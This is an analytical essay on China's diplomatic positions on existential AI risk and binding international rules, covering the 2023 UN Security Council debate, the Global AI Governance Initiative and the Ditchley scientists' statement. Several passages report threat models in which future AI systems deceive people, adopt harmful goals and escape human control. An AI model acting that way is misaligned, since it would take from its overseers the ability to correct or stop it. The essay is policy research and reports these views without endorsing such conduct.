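# China's position on existential risk from AI and its calls for international rules at the AI summits

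## What existential risk and binding rules mean, and who speaks for China

The dangers of artificial intelligence became a subject of high-level diplomacy in 2023, when the United Nations Security Council held its first debate on AI and Britain hosted the first AI summit. China took part in both. Its officials have warned that AI could slip out of human control, and they want the United Nations to lead in making rules. Some of China's best-known computer scientists have gone further, speaking of human extinction and asking for mandatory controls on the most advanced systems. Has China, as a state, asked for binding international rules against existential risk from AI, and did its requests change what governments agreed at the summits?

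The AI summits are a series of meetings between governments. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea followed in Seoul in May 2024, with Britain as co-host, then France in Paris in February 2025 and India in New Delhi in February 2026. Switzerland will host the next one in Geneva in the first half of 2027, and the United Arab Emirates plans to host the 2028 summit, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*.

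### Existential risk and loss of control

Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently ends humanity's control over its future. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intent and people can no longer correct or stop them. Chinese officials call it *shikong* (失控), an ordinary word also used for a skidding car. Discussions of both dangers usually concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model at the frontier in 2023 was far behind it by 2026.

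The two dangers are easy to confuse, and confusing them can lead to a misreading of China's position. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), which the countries at Bletchley Park commissioned to survey the science, drew on more than 100 experts. It defines loss of control as occurring only when one or more general-purpose systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Experts differ widely on how likely that is.

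Losing control of AI systems that run much of the world is an existential catastrophe if people can never regain control, because humanity would lose its future even if nobody died. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes extinction as one possible outcome and the complete and lasting marginalisation of humanity as another. If people can regain control at great cost, the loss is a more familiar kind of disaster, not an existential one.

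Other definitions set a much lower threshold. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models covers the risk of people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", a wording found in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). One policy practitioner said in an interview for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) that "loss of control" covers a "very wide spectrum" of events. On the loosest reading, it includes a chatbot getting round one of its guardrails. So a Chinese minister who warns of loss of control may mean a faulty product or the end of human rule, and readers can tell which only from the rest of the speech.

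### From a principle to a treaty

A binding rule is an obligation under international law, normally in a treaty that states ratify. Most of what governments have endorsed on AI is far weaker. There are four levels of commitment to distinguish: a principle, a political declaration, an international institution, and a treaty with verification. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* (2023) mentions an example of each from outside AI. The paper sets out a programme for world security with twenty priorities, ranging from nuclear weapons to food supply.

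The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a set of standards of conduct for scientists, are an example of principles. The ministry encourages their use "on a voluntary basis", and a laboratory that ignores them breaks no law. A political declaration goes a step further, because leaders publicly commit themselves to a common text. In January 2022, the leaders of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They can be embarrassed if they go back on this, but no inspector checks on them. The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which China joined, is also a political declaration.

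The World Health Organization is an institution with members, staff, a budget and a permanent agenda, though much of what it issues is advice. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a treaty with verification, under which members declare their stocks and must let inspectors in.

The term "institution" is ambiguous because it covers bodies with very different powers. In spring 2023, three co-founders of the AI company OpenAI proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon backed the idea, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts. The atomic agency sends inspectors to check that states keep nuclear material out of weapons, so a body on that model would also verify compliance. A government that asks for an "AI institution" but leaves out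 inspection may want something much closer to a conference with a secretariat.

### Whose words count as China's

In July 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns against building superintelligent AI, published *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a collection of encouraging Chinese statements. It quotes President Xi Jinping, a vice-premier, an ambassador and several professors in a single bulleted list. The quotations are useful, but readers can't tell from the list alone which ones express state policy and which are scientists' opinions.

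China specialists have long sorted such statements by how authoritative they are. Michael Swaine used this approach in his 2012 paper *Chinese Leadership and Elite Responses to the U.S. Pacific Pivot*, with help from Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of Chinese politics. Miller's rule is that a comment has the authority of the body that issues it. Swaine counted sources as authoritative only if they explicitly speak for the regime. He put certain articles in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, in a middle category. These articles appear under pen names that pun on the office behind them. He classed signed articles by scholars and most other commentary as non-authoritative.

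The sorting changed what he found about China's response to the American military and diplomatic turn towards Asia. Chinese officials had said little about it, and only in mild terms, while Party, military and government media had published about a hundred non-authoritative pieces, many of them far more hostile. Someone who had read only those pieces would have misjudged the government's position.

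In a rough ranking of Chinese statements on AI, Xi's speeches come first, since he leads both the Party and the state. Formal decisions of the Party's Central Committee come next, though inside China they may well count for more, because they carry the authority of the whole leadership and officials everywhere have to act on them. *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (Howard Wang, 2025) describes rounds of drafting and comment before the Politburo, the Party's inner leadership, approves a decision. The 2013 decision on economic reform took 200 days to draft.

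The foreign ministry's initiatives, action plans and position papers, in which it has settled every line, rank below these. (Domestic safety frameworks are different because they address Chinese developers and contain no requests to other states.) Ambassadors and vice-ministers also speak for China, but their speeches rank lower still because a speech on one occasion commits a government less than a published position does. Within the ministry's output, Swaine ranks a formal ministry statement above a spokesperson's statement, and puts answers at the daily press briefing at the bottom.

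The authority of articles in Party publications is harder to judge because it depends more on who signed them than on where they appeared. *People's Daily* editorials represent the Central Committee, and *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, belongs to the same committee. But both also print essays by individuals. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) explains that an essay signed by a scholar or Party member lacks the authority of a text approved by a committee.

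Scientists who speak for themselves are the least authoritative sources on China's position, however eminent they are. The one most often mistaken for a spokesman is Yi Zeng, who warned the Security Council of human extinction in July 2023. The UN Security Council record lists him as a briefer from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, in the same sentence as a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic. China's ambassador spoke separately. The *Global Times*, a state-run tabloid, printed Zeng's text the next day, but that did not make it official, since in Swaine's judgement nothing in that paper is authoritative "in any meaningful sense".

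Scientists' views may still indicate where policy is heading. Academics in China often carry ideas to the leadership, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). The paper examines the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents the country in talks with foreign AI safety institutes. The association's experts include a former vice foreign minister and an adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Its leaders say it has government support. Singer, Elmgren and Guest find this credible but could not establish what its relationship with the government is.

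Wang warns that such rankings describe tendencies, not laws. A more serious limit is that Party leaders argue out policy in internal papers and publish the result, so outsiders don't see the disagreements behind it. Public texts are therefore good evidence of what China has asked for, but much weaker evidence of how worried anyone in Beijing is.

### What China had asked for before July 2023

In July 2017, the State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Only a few lines of DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) cover China's international aims. Under the plan, China would take part in global governance, deepen cooperation on laws and "international rules", and strengthen the study of common problems "such as robot alienation and safety supervision".

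"Robot alienation" is the closest the drafters came to mentioning loss of control. In Marxist vocabulary, alienation happens when something people have made gains power over them, so the phrase may well refer to machines that turn on their makers. But the drafters did not explain it, and they wanted research on the problem rather than limits on AI. They also called for "international AI organizations", but they listed this request among plans for foreign acquisitions, joint research centres and technical standards, which makes it industrial policy more than risk control.

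The plan also applies the principle of controllability (可控, *kekong*) to different concerns in two passages, neither of which is about AI escaping its makers' control. One calls for AI to develop in a "safe, reliable, and controllable" way and lists concerns about jobs, privacy, economic security and social stability. The other links "secure and controllable" applications with occupying the "technological commanding heights", which sounds more like a concern about dependence on foreign suppliers.

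The "safe, reliable, controllable" formula has returned many times since, including in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' 2025 submission to the United Nations on military AI. It resembles what Party officials call a *tifa* (提法), a set phrase that leaders fix and subordinates repeat word for word. Wang advises looking at where a *tifa* appears rather than counting repetitions. By that standard, a new phrase in a high-ranking text would be news in a way that another official's call for controllable AI is not.

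China made its boldest request of these years in December 2021, in a position paper submitted to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) called for "the establishment of a universal international regime" and said that people must keep control of weapon systems and be able to suspend them at any time.

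This comes close to the later language about a stop button, but the diplomats warned of arms races, miscalculation, misuse and the spread of weapons. They did not discuss AI systems that resist their operators. "Regime" can also mean either a treaty or a body of shared norms, and the ministry went on to ask for frameworks and norms "based on broad consensus". It did not propose treaty text or inspections.

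Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, brought a second paper to the same convention's meeting in Geneva on 16 November 2022, the state news agency Xinhua (2022) reported. The Chinese government's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022) comes closer to the warnings that followed than any other document before July 2023. It calls on each government to "bear in mind worst-case scenarios" and to make its own country's developers ensure that AI stays "always under the control of humans".

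China wanted "international agreement on the issue of AI ethics", with full respect for the principles and practices of different countries. The English could mean a treaty or a consensus, but consensus seems the better reading because the wording leaves room for national practice. Chinese diplomats also objected in both papers to barriers to the spread of technology. The objection in the ethics paper had a clear target, since the United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China a month earlier.

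The Global Security Initiative concept paper, published three months later, calls for "an international mechanism with broad participation" on AI and other emerging technologies, its fifteenth priority, together with frameworks, standards and norms. It does not mention loss of control, so the ministry was less explicit on that point than it had been in November. On outer space, the sixteenth priority, the ministry backed "the negotiation and conclusion of an international legal instrument on arms control".

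The best evidence on whether China was asking for binding rules on AI is that the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in neighbouring paragraphs, asked for a legal instrument on space and a mechanism on AI. The difference may partly reflect that space arms control is a much older subject. It can't be because AI falls outside the work of the ministry's Department of Arms Control, since the ministry's *Artificial Intelligence Issues*, a list of China's official positions on AI, is on that department's website, next to the lists on nuclear weapons and outer space.

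None of the four documents contains a warning of human extinction. Ambassador Zhang Jun presented them to the Security Council in July 2023 as proof of a responsible record. In *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (Zhang, 2023), he summed up the 2017 plan by its principles of technology leadership, systematic planning, market orientation and open source, but left out robot alienation.

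## July 2023: China and other states at the UN Security Council

Zhang spoke in New York on 18 July 2023, at the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI. He told other governments what China wanted from them and ended by summarizing China's record. All fifteen members spoke that morning and had received the same questions in advance, so the meeting offers the best comparison between China and other states from before the AI summits.

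Britain held the Council's presidency that month and chose the subject. Its ambassador, Barbara Woodward (2023), sent members a concept note with three questions in *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative*. She asked how they could promote safe and responsible AI, how the UN could use AI in its peace operations, and how the Council could "better monitor and prevent" the risk that AI makes conflicts worse. She didn't ask about extinction or treaties, but she mentioned leading experts' warnings that more general AI, "as yet undeveloped", could "endanger humanity", which gave delegates an opening to discuss that risk.

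The delegates did not have to agree on anything. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a forecast from early July, listed no expected outcome, and the meeting ended without one. A delegate who wanted a treaty could therefore ask for one at little risk, so a government's decision not to ask is stronger evidence that it didn't want one.

Zhang spoke in Chinese. There are two English versions of his speech, one in the verbatim record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023) and the other in the Chinese mission's own text. They differ at a few important points, where the Chinese-language record of the UN Security Council (2023) has his actual words.

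### Zhang Jun's five principles

Zhang began with the familiar harms of privacy breaches, false information, inequality and lost jobs. He described only misuse, particularly by terrorists and extremists, as a significant threat to international peace. He said AI was a "double-edged sword" at an early stage of development, and that countries should discuss "guiding principles" for governing it, with the United Nations in a central coordinating role. He then set out five principles, which he called preliminary.

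The first was to put ethics first. Zhang argued that AI's effects may go beyond what people can understand, so its development should put people first and serve good ends. Otherwise, he said, the technology could end up "running away from us like a wild horse". The Chinese phrase, *tuojiang de yema* (脱缰的野马), describes a horse that has slipped its reins and is a stock expression for anything that has got out of hand. Zhang said countries should gradually build up ethical norms, laws and policies on this basis, while remaining free to choose systems "in line with their own national conditions".

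Most of Zhang's concrete requests came under the second principle, safety and controllability. He wanted the international community to set up systems for warning of risks and responding to them, and to "ensure that risks beyond human control do not occur". He said that machines must not kill autonomously. He also said that leading technology companies should make clear who is responsible for what, and avoid "developing or using risky technologies that may have serious negative consequences". That last request is the closest he came to asking for limits on development, but he addressed it to companies and didn't say who would enforce it.

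Zhang also asked for testing and evaluation over the whole life cycle of AI systems. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had just devoted much of his briefing to testing, and had cited China's new rules on generative AI as one of the policies that depend on it. Few would oppose Zhang's request, but Clark had warned that there were no standards, or even best practices, for testing frontier systems for misuse and safety.

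In the UN's English record, the purpose of the testing is to make sure that humankind can "press the pause button at critical moments". The Chinese mission's version says "stop button", which is the accurate translation of Zhang's words, *tingzhi jian* (停止键). Someone who reads only the UN's English could easily think that Zhang was echoing *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a March 2023 open letter that had asked laboratories to suspend the training of their most powerful systems for six months. He was asking that people be able to switch AI systems off. A government can insist on that and still want its companies to build more powerful systems as fast as they can.

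Zhang's third principle was fairness. He said developing countries should have equal access to AI and more say in decisions about it. He accused rivals of building exclusive clubs and maliciously obstructing other countries' progress in pursuit of "technological hegemony". The UN's translators wrote that "certain developed countries" were doing this, while the Chinese mission wrote "a certain developed country". The Chinese word, *gebie* (个别), can mean one or a few. Zhang clearly had the United States and its chip restrictions in mind, and the mission's use of the singular leaves less doubt about this.

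Zhang continued the attack in his fourth principle, openness. In the English record he opposes "exclusive clubs", but in Chinese he said *xiaoyuan gaoqiang* (小院高墙), "small yard, high fence", which is American officials' own term for their policy of strictly guarding a few sensitive technologies. Any agreement to limit frontier AI would probably have to control who gets the most advanced chips. Zhang was objecting to controls that one country had imposed on another, but he didn't suggest that China would welcome controls that both accepted.

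The fifth principle, peaceful use, was that states should not use AI to seek military hegemony or to undermine other countries' sovereignty and territorial integrity. Zhang suggested that the Security Council could study how AI affects conflicts and add to the UN's tools for keeping peace. This was a modest suggestion, but it implied that the Council was the right place to discuss AI, a point that Security Council Report had predicted the day before would be disputed. Zhang also took credit for bringing the subject to the Council in May 2021, at an informal meeting on emerging technologies, but did not mention that Kenya and Mexico had organised the meeting with China.

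Newspapers did not treat the speech as a warning of catastrophe. Minlu Zhang's *Chinese envoy calls for multilateralism in AI governance* (2023), in the state-run *China Daily*, included the sentence about risks beyond human control but left out the references to the wild horse and the stop button. The South China Morning Post's headline, *China hits out at 'a certain country'*, was about the quarrel over technology. That choice was reasonable, since the ambassador spent a good deal of the speech on the quarrel.

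### Whether Zhang named extinction or asked for a treaty

Zhang did not mention extinction or use any other term for existential risk. He also did not say *shikong*, the usual word for loss of control, though his horse metaphor and the phrase "risks beyond human control" come close to it. He didn't explain how AI might escape control, which systems could do it, or how likely it was. His words apply equally to a superintelligent system and to trading software that wrecks a market. The speech is good evidence that a Chinese official was willing to raise loss of control in the UN's most powerful body, but poor evidence that he meant existential risk.

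He did not ask for a treaty either. When he said he wanted countries to develop "laws, regulations and policy systems for AI", he almost certainly meant domestic rather than international law. The sentence goes on to mention each country's right to its own system, and he used the same Chinese phrase for laws and regulations, *falü fagui* (法律法规), a few minutes later for China's own legislation.

Zhang was vaguer about institutions. He repeated the call for an "international mechanism" from February's Global Security Initiative concept paper, and he supported UN Secretary-General António Guterres in bringing all parties together for discussions. Guterres had just proposed a new UN body for AI. Zhang said only that many of the Secretary-General's proposals "deserve our study", which neither committed China to them nor ruled them out.

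In July 2023 China was asking for principles and for a UN-led discussion that might one day produce an institution. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, described Zhang and the scientist Yi Zeng as "expressing hopes for international action" to reduce risks. "Hopes" seems about right for Zhang, but the two men had hoped for rather different things. China did not publish its own formal position on AI governance as a whole until October, when it announced the Global AI Governance Initiative.

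### Yi Zeng's personal view

Britain, as president, invited the outside speakers. Early in July, Security Council Report expected them to be Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Kai-Fu Lee, a co-founder of the Chinese investment firm Sinovation Ventures. By the day of the meeting, Clark and Zeng had replaced them. Both line-ups paired someone from a Western AI company with a prominent figure from Chinese AI, which looks deliberate. Zeng began by telling the Council that he was giving his "personal view".

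However, he sat on China's national governance committee for new-generation AI and had led the team that wrote the Beijing AI Principles of 2019. A few weeks after the meeting, he told *TIME*'s Will Henshall (2023) that he was "highly involved in policymaking", so Chinese officials may well have heard his views before the Council did. He thought it was his duty to tell the world that Chinese scientists and policymakers had similar ideas to their counterparts abroad.

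These views were not new. In May 2023 Zeng had signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) listed him, along with Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua University, among more than 370 early signatories.

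Zeng gave the Council two arguments that AI could cause human extinction. The first concerns systems much like those of 2023 and does not assume that AI would want to harm anyone. Zeng said that these systems process information without understanding it, and that people have not found a way to protect themselves if AI exploits human weaknesses. An AI system that did so, he said, "would not even know what we mean by humans, death and life".

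Zeng had spelled out the steps a month earlier in *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (2023), an article for his own institute, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance. He argued that AI makes kinds of mistakes that people can't predict, and that one of these might someday threaten human survival. The system would not recognise the danger, because it does not understand what survival is, and people might not notice in time to step in. He also warned that AI could inflame hostility and prejudice between groups, or take the form of lethal autonomous weapons. He considered these dangers more pressing than those of superintelligence.

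His second argument is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He told the Council that people have not given such a system any "practical reasons why it should protect humankind" and that finding some may take decades. The argument he gave there has a gap, since a machine with no reason to protect people doesn't necessarily have a reason to hurt them. The June article partly fills this gap by adding that a superintelligence might see humans as humans see ants, and that many people believe it would compete with humans for resources.

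As a remedy, Zeng suggested that humans may need to change how they treat one another, other species and the environment. He didn't explain how this would help, but he may have meant that a superintelligence would follow the example humans set in how they treat weaker creatures.

The first argument explains how a disaster might start more convincingly than it explains extinction. A badly designed AI system could plausibly help start a war, but Zeng did not show how that war, or any other accident with the AI of 2023, would kill everyone. The second argument does imply extinction if its premises hold, but they concern a technology that nobody had built. Zeng had only a few minutes, and he gave the Council conclusions with very little of the reasoning behind them.

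His request was mild compared with his fears. He suggested that the Council consider setting up a working group on AI for peace and security to look at near-term and long-term dangers. He thought experts would agree on the science more easily than diplomats and could then advise the Council's members. In a June article, he had suggested a larger body, a Global AI Safety Committee with every country as a member. The *Global Times* ran the article under the headline "Global AI regulations needed urgently to ensure future human safety", though he proposed a "global collaboration mechanism" in it and no specific regulations.

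Zeng also said that AI should never replace human decision-making, that humans should always make the final decision on the use of nuclear weapons, and that the United Nations "must play a central role" in setting up a framework for AI. In the version published by the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023), he spoke of AI "replacing" humankind as well as causing its extinction. He did not ask for a treaty in either version. Zhang and Zeng disagreed much more about how bad things could get than about what the UN should do next. This briefing did not include the mandatory controls for which Chinese scientists later became known.

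No speaker responded directly to Zeng's warning. Zhang thanked both briefers for their insights. Switzerland's ambassador quoted Zeng, but only his remark that AI should never pretend to be human. Albania's ambassador noted that "some, more alarmist" people had warned of risks to civilisation, before turning to other problems.

### What Guterres and the other members wanted

Guterres went further than Zhang in both the danger he described and the institution he wanted. He reminded members that the creators of generative AI had themselves warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) welcomed calls from some states for a new UN entity to deal with such risks. He named three models: the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has inspectors; the International Civil Aviation Organization,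 which sets technical standards; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research and leaves policy to governments.

Guterres wanted his new entity to "establish and administer internationally agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance", which is well beyond what the climate panel does. But he acknowledged the obstacles. Powerful models were already in public hands, and private companies lead the field. AI tools can also cross borders and leave hardly a trace, so inspectors would find them much harder to track than uranium.

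As a first step, Guterres was convening an advisory board to report on the options by the end of 2023. He did not say which states had called for a new entity, and none of the fifteen Council members endorsed one that morning. China's promise to study his proposals was therefore fairly typical. The table compares his position with those of ten members.

| Speaker | On extinction or loss of control | What the speaker asked for |
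|---|---|---|
| Guterres | Cited warnings of "existential risks" | A new UN entity, after a report by an advisory board |
| China | "Wild horse", stop button; no mention of extinction | Guiding principles, warning systems, testing, UN coordination |
| Britain | A passing reference to "risks to humanity" | A summit on AI safety, plus work in existing forums |
| United States | Neither | Voluntary frameworks and a political declaration on military AI |
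| France | Neither | Future standards through the UN; rules within Europe |
| Russia | Saw no proven link between AI and threats to peace | Years of expert discussion; no supranational oversight |
| Brazil | A warning about AI combined with nuclear weapons | Long-term discussion in the General Assembly |
| United Arab Emirates | Neither | Common rules soon, without overregulation |
| Mozambique | Some models already exceed their creators' control | A treaty if credible evidence of existential risk emerges |
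| Malta | Neither | Universal instruments and a global agreement on standards |
| Ecuador | AI must "serve us rather than destroy us" | A legally binding international framework |

China was the only one of the five permanent members to warn in its speech that AI might escape human control. This counts against the idea that China took up the subject only after Western governments had made it respectable at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety. It doesn't show that China was more worried than Britain, which had included the danger to humanity in its concept note and was about to host that summit.

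Britain's foreign secretary, James Cleverly, spoke mostly about weapons, disinformation and the benefits of AI. He proposed no UN oversight, although *The UK Is Angling for Global Oversight of AI Through the UN* (2023), on the website PassBlue, had led readers to expect something more ambitious. He praised several existing forums, some open to every country and others, such as the Group of Seven, limited to rich democracies. His main offer was the summit planned for the autumn. The UK government said in a press release that the summit would "agree targeted, rapid, internationally coordinated action". Zhang did not mention the summit, although Cleverly had described it to the Council shortly before.

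The American delegate, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, spoke immediately after Zhang. He listed only voluntary policies: guidelines for managing AI risks, a White House blueprint for an AI bill of rights, and a proposed political declaration on military AI that he invited other states to endorse. He also said that no state should use AI to "censor, constrain, repress or disempower people". He named no country, but China was an obvious target, and Zhang had likewise accused the United States without naming it. Neither of the two leading AI powers asked for a binding rule.

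Russia was the most hostile to international oversight. Its delegate, Dmitry Polyanskiy, doubted that AI belonged on the Council's agenda and read out an AI system's answer to the question of whether AI threatens peace. He wanted a professional discussion of the risks, which he said was "likely to take years". He opposed "supranational oversight bodies" for AI and said that no country should impose its norms on others.

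China and Russia both defended national sovereignty and blamed Western behaviour, but they differed on institutions. Polyanskiy rejected the sort of body Guterres had in mind, while Zhang kept the possibility open and was happy for the Council to study AI.

Brazil's ambassador raised another objection to the Council, arguing that AI was mainly a civilian technology and that members should not "overly securitize the topic". He preferred the General Assembly, where every country has a seat. Ghana's delegate also wanted the UN's whole membership to develop the rules. Zhang similarly called for developing countries to have a greater voice, but he did not say that the Assembly should take over. China has a veto in the Council but only one of 193 votes in the Assembly, which may have made him less eager to move the discussion there.

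Support for common rules did not always mean support for strict ones. The minister from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) wanted states to agree on "rules of the road" before it was too late, but in the same speech he warned against "overly rigid rules" because emerging economies needed flexibility to innovate. Zhang also wanted developing countries to gain more from AI, and many of the governments whose support China was seeking had as much reason as the UAE to resist tight limits.

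France called the United Nations an "irreplaceable framework" and looked to a UN summit in 2024 to help draw up "the standards of tomorrow". Its ambassador was most concerned about information warfare. France showed no interest in a global treaty that morning, but not because of a general dislike of binding law, since it was helping to write rules on AI within the European Union and the Council of Europe. Malta, another EU member, wanted common standards for the whole world. Its ambassador called for "universal instruments" to put values into practice and for a global agreement on responsible use, but she did not say whether the agreement would legally bind states.

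Ecuador did call for a "legally binding international framework". Its ambassador told the Council that "ethical principles and responsible behaviour are indispensable but not sufficient". This could almost be a reply to Zhang's demand to put ethics first, though most speakers that morning had relied on principles of some kind. The passages before and after it deal with weapons, so Ecuador may have been thinking mainly of military AI. Binding rules in that area were already a well-established cause, and Guterres wanted a binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons by 2026.

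Only Mozambique connected a treaty to existential risk. Its deputy foreign minister said that if "credible evidence" emerged that AI posed such a risk, it would be crucial to negotiate an intergovernmental treaty "to govern and monitor its use". He didn't explain what evidence would count or who would judge it. He had just told members that certain models already surpassed the understanding and control of their creators, but he evidently did not consider this enough evidence of existential risk.

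Any delegation could therefore have demanded binding rules on AI, and two small states made versions of that demand. Unlike China, neither had a frontier AI industry that a treaty would hold back. Zhang said China would "continue to prioritize development".

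## October 2023: the government's initiative and the scientists' statement

On 18 October 2023, three months after Zhang's speech, Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in his keynote speech at the Belt and Road Forum, a conference in Beijing for countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. On 31 October, the day before the summit opened at Bletchley Park, nineteen people from Chinese and Western institutions published a joint statement that warned of existential risk and asked governments for mandatory controls on advanced AI. The text of the government's initiative does not support the view that the Chinese government fears for human survival or wants to license AI developers. That impression comes from conflating the initiative with the joint statement.

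### The Global AI Governance Initiative

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is barely two pages long and lists what China "would like to suggest" to other countries. The ministry wrote that AI carries "unpredictable risks" and that governing it "bears on the future of humanity". The dangers it named were misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs, disinformation, discrimination and leaks of personal data. It did not mention extinction or describe how AI might escape control.

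Under a clause about testing in the initiative, organisations that develop AI should make it more explainable and predictable, and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The ministry didn't say who would check this. In its November 2022 paper on AI ethics, China had wanted governments to make their developers ensure human control, but the initiative placed the duty on developers alone. It also left out the stop button and warning systems that Zhang had requested in July. The demand for human control was now vaguer, though it carried more authority because Xi had announced it.

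The ministry doesn't seem to have regarded the sentence about human control as central. Its *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published on the day of Xi's speech, lists the initiative's "core components". The list includes opposition to exclusive groups, risk-level testing and the word "controllable", but not that sentence. Vice-Minister Wu Zhaohui did repeat the point about human control two weeks later at Bletchley Park, to an audience that had gathered to discuss such risks.

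The testing clause has more substance. The ministry wanted countries to promote "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" and to manage AI by tier and category. Regulators would sort systems by the harm they could do and treat the higher tiers more strictly, which is also the basic idea of the European Union's AI Act. But the ministry did not define the levels or say what should happen to a system that failed a test. It is also unclear whether the ministry meant one global scheme or a separate one in each country.

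Even so, this is the clause that negotiators could most easily turn into a binding rule, because a treaty could specify the tests and oblige states to require them. The ministry also opposed using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs, which lawyers could build on because non-intervention is already a principle of international law. The ministry asked for better laws on privacy and data security, but only "gradually", and these would most naturally be domestic. For military AI, it asked major countries to be "prudent and responsible", which is too vague to enforce.

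Several other clauses would make outside supervision harder. The ministry said that all countries, whatever their size or social system, "should have equal rights to develop and use AI", but didn't say whether a country could lose that right by developing AI recklessly. It also wanted governments to decide by consensus, move gradually and fully respect differences between national policies. A country that opposed an inspection scheme could cite any of these principles, and under consensus it could block the scheme.

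The ministry also objected to "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology. The United States had tightened its restrictions on advanced chips the day before Xi spoke, although Chinese officials must have settled the text earlier. The word "unilateral" leaves some room for export controls that many countries agree on, but the ministry gave no sign that it wanted any. It called for AI to be available to the public "under open-source terms". A model that thousands of people have downloaded is much harder for a government to restrict than one that runs on a single company's servers.

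The last sentence contains the biggest change since July, when Zhang supported an international "mechanism" and offered only to study Guterres's proposals. The ministry now supported discussions within the UN "to establish an international institution to govern AI", though this committed China only to the discussions. The sentence ends a passage about giving developing countries a greater voice and helping them catch up, so the institution might have been intended more to share technology than to restrain it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4* called the Initiative China's most comprehensive document so far on international AI governance, but found it unclear what sort of institution the government would support. It expected China to seek a strong presence for developing countries.

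In *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, Ambassador Zhang (2023) sent the Initiative to the UN Secretary-General for his "reference" and asked him to circulate it as a document of the General Assembly. Zhang requested this under five agenda items, including those on the biological weapons convention and the criminal use of information technology. Circulation put China's views on the UN record, but Zhang did not attach a draft resolution, and other countries did not have to respond.

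### The Ditchley statement

The scientists had met earlier in October at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The conveners were Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal; Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) has the full statement in English and Chinese.

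The signatories warned that users could easily get round the safety filters on existing frontier systems, and that those systems might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. They also saw "a serious risk that future AI systems may escape human control altogether". They added that even aligned systems, which do what their designers intend, could weaken existing institutions or take power away from them. They concluded that together these dangers meant AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades".

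The conclusion depends mostly on loss of control, since a terrorist weapon could kill millions of people without threatening the species. But the signatories did not explain how an AI system would escape or why nobody could regain control of it. They also gave only one sentence to the danger from aligned systems, though that danger could arise without any malfunction.

Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang had co-written a fuller version of the argument in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a 24-author article published the same month. According to Concordia AI's summary, future autonomous systems could adopt harmful goals, deceive people and gain influence in society until humans irreversibly lost control. The article warns that this could end in "the marginalization or even extinction of humanity".

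The Ditchley statement does not contain the word "extinction", but FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), an account by one of the organisers, gives the aim of the meeting as preventing worst-case outcomes "including, but not limited to, human extinction". The press release gives the same aim without those words. Two of the Chinese signatories, Ya-Qin Zhang and Yi Zeng, had already endorsed the one-sentence statement on extinction in May.

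The scientists' statement is far more specific about measures than about the reasoning behind them. The signatories recommended that governments require registration of models above "a certain capability threshold". Registration would cover the creation, sale and use of these models, including open-source copies and modified versions, so that governments could see risks as they emerged. The signatories did not specify the threshold, which would be hard to apply before training because nobody knows for certain what a model will be able to do until it exists. They also recommended that governments monitor large data centres and track accidents.

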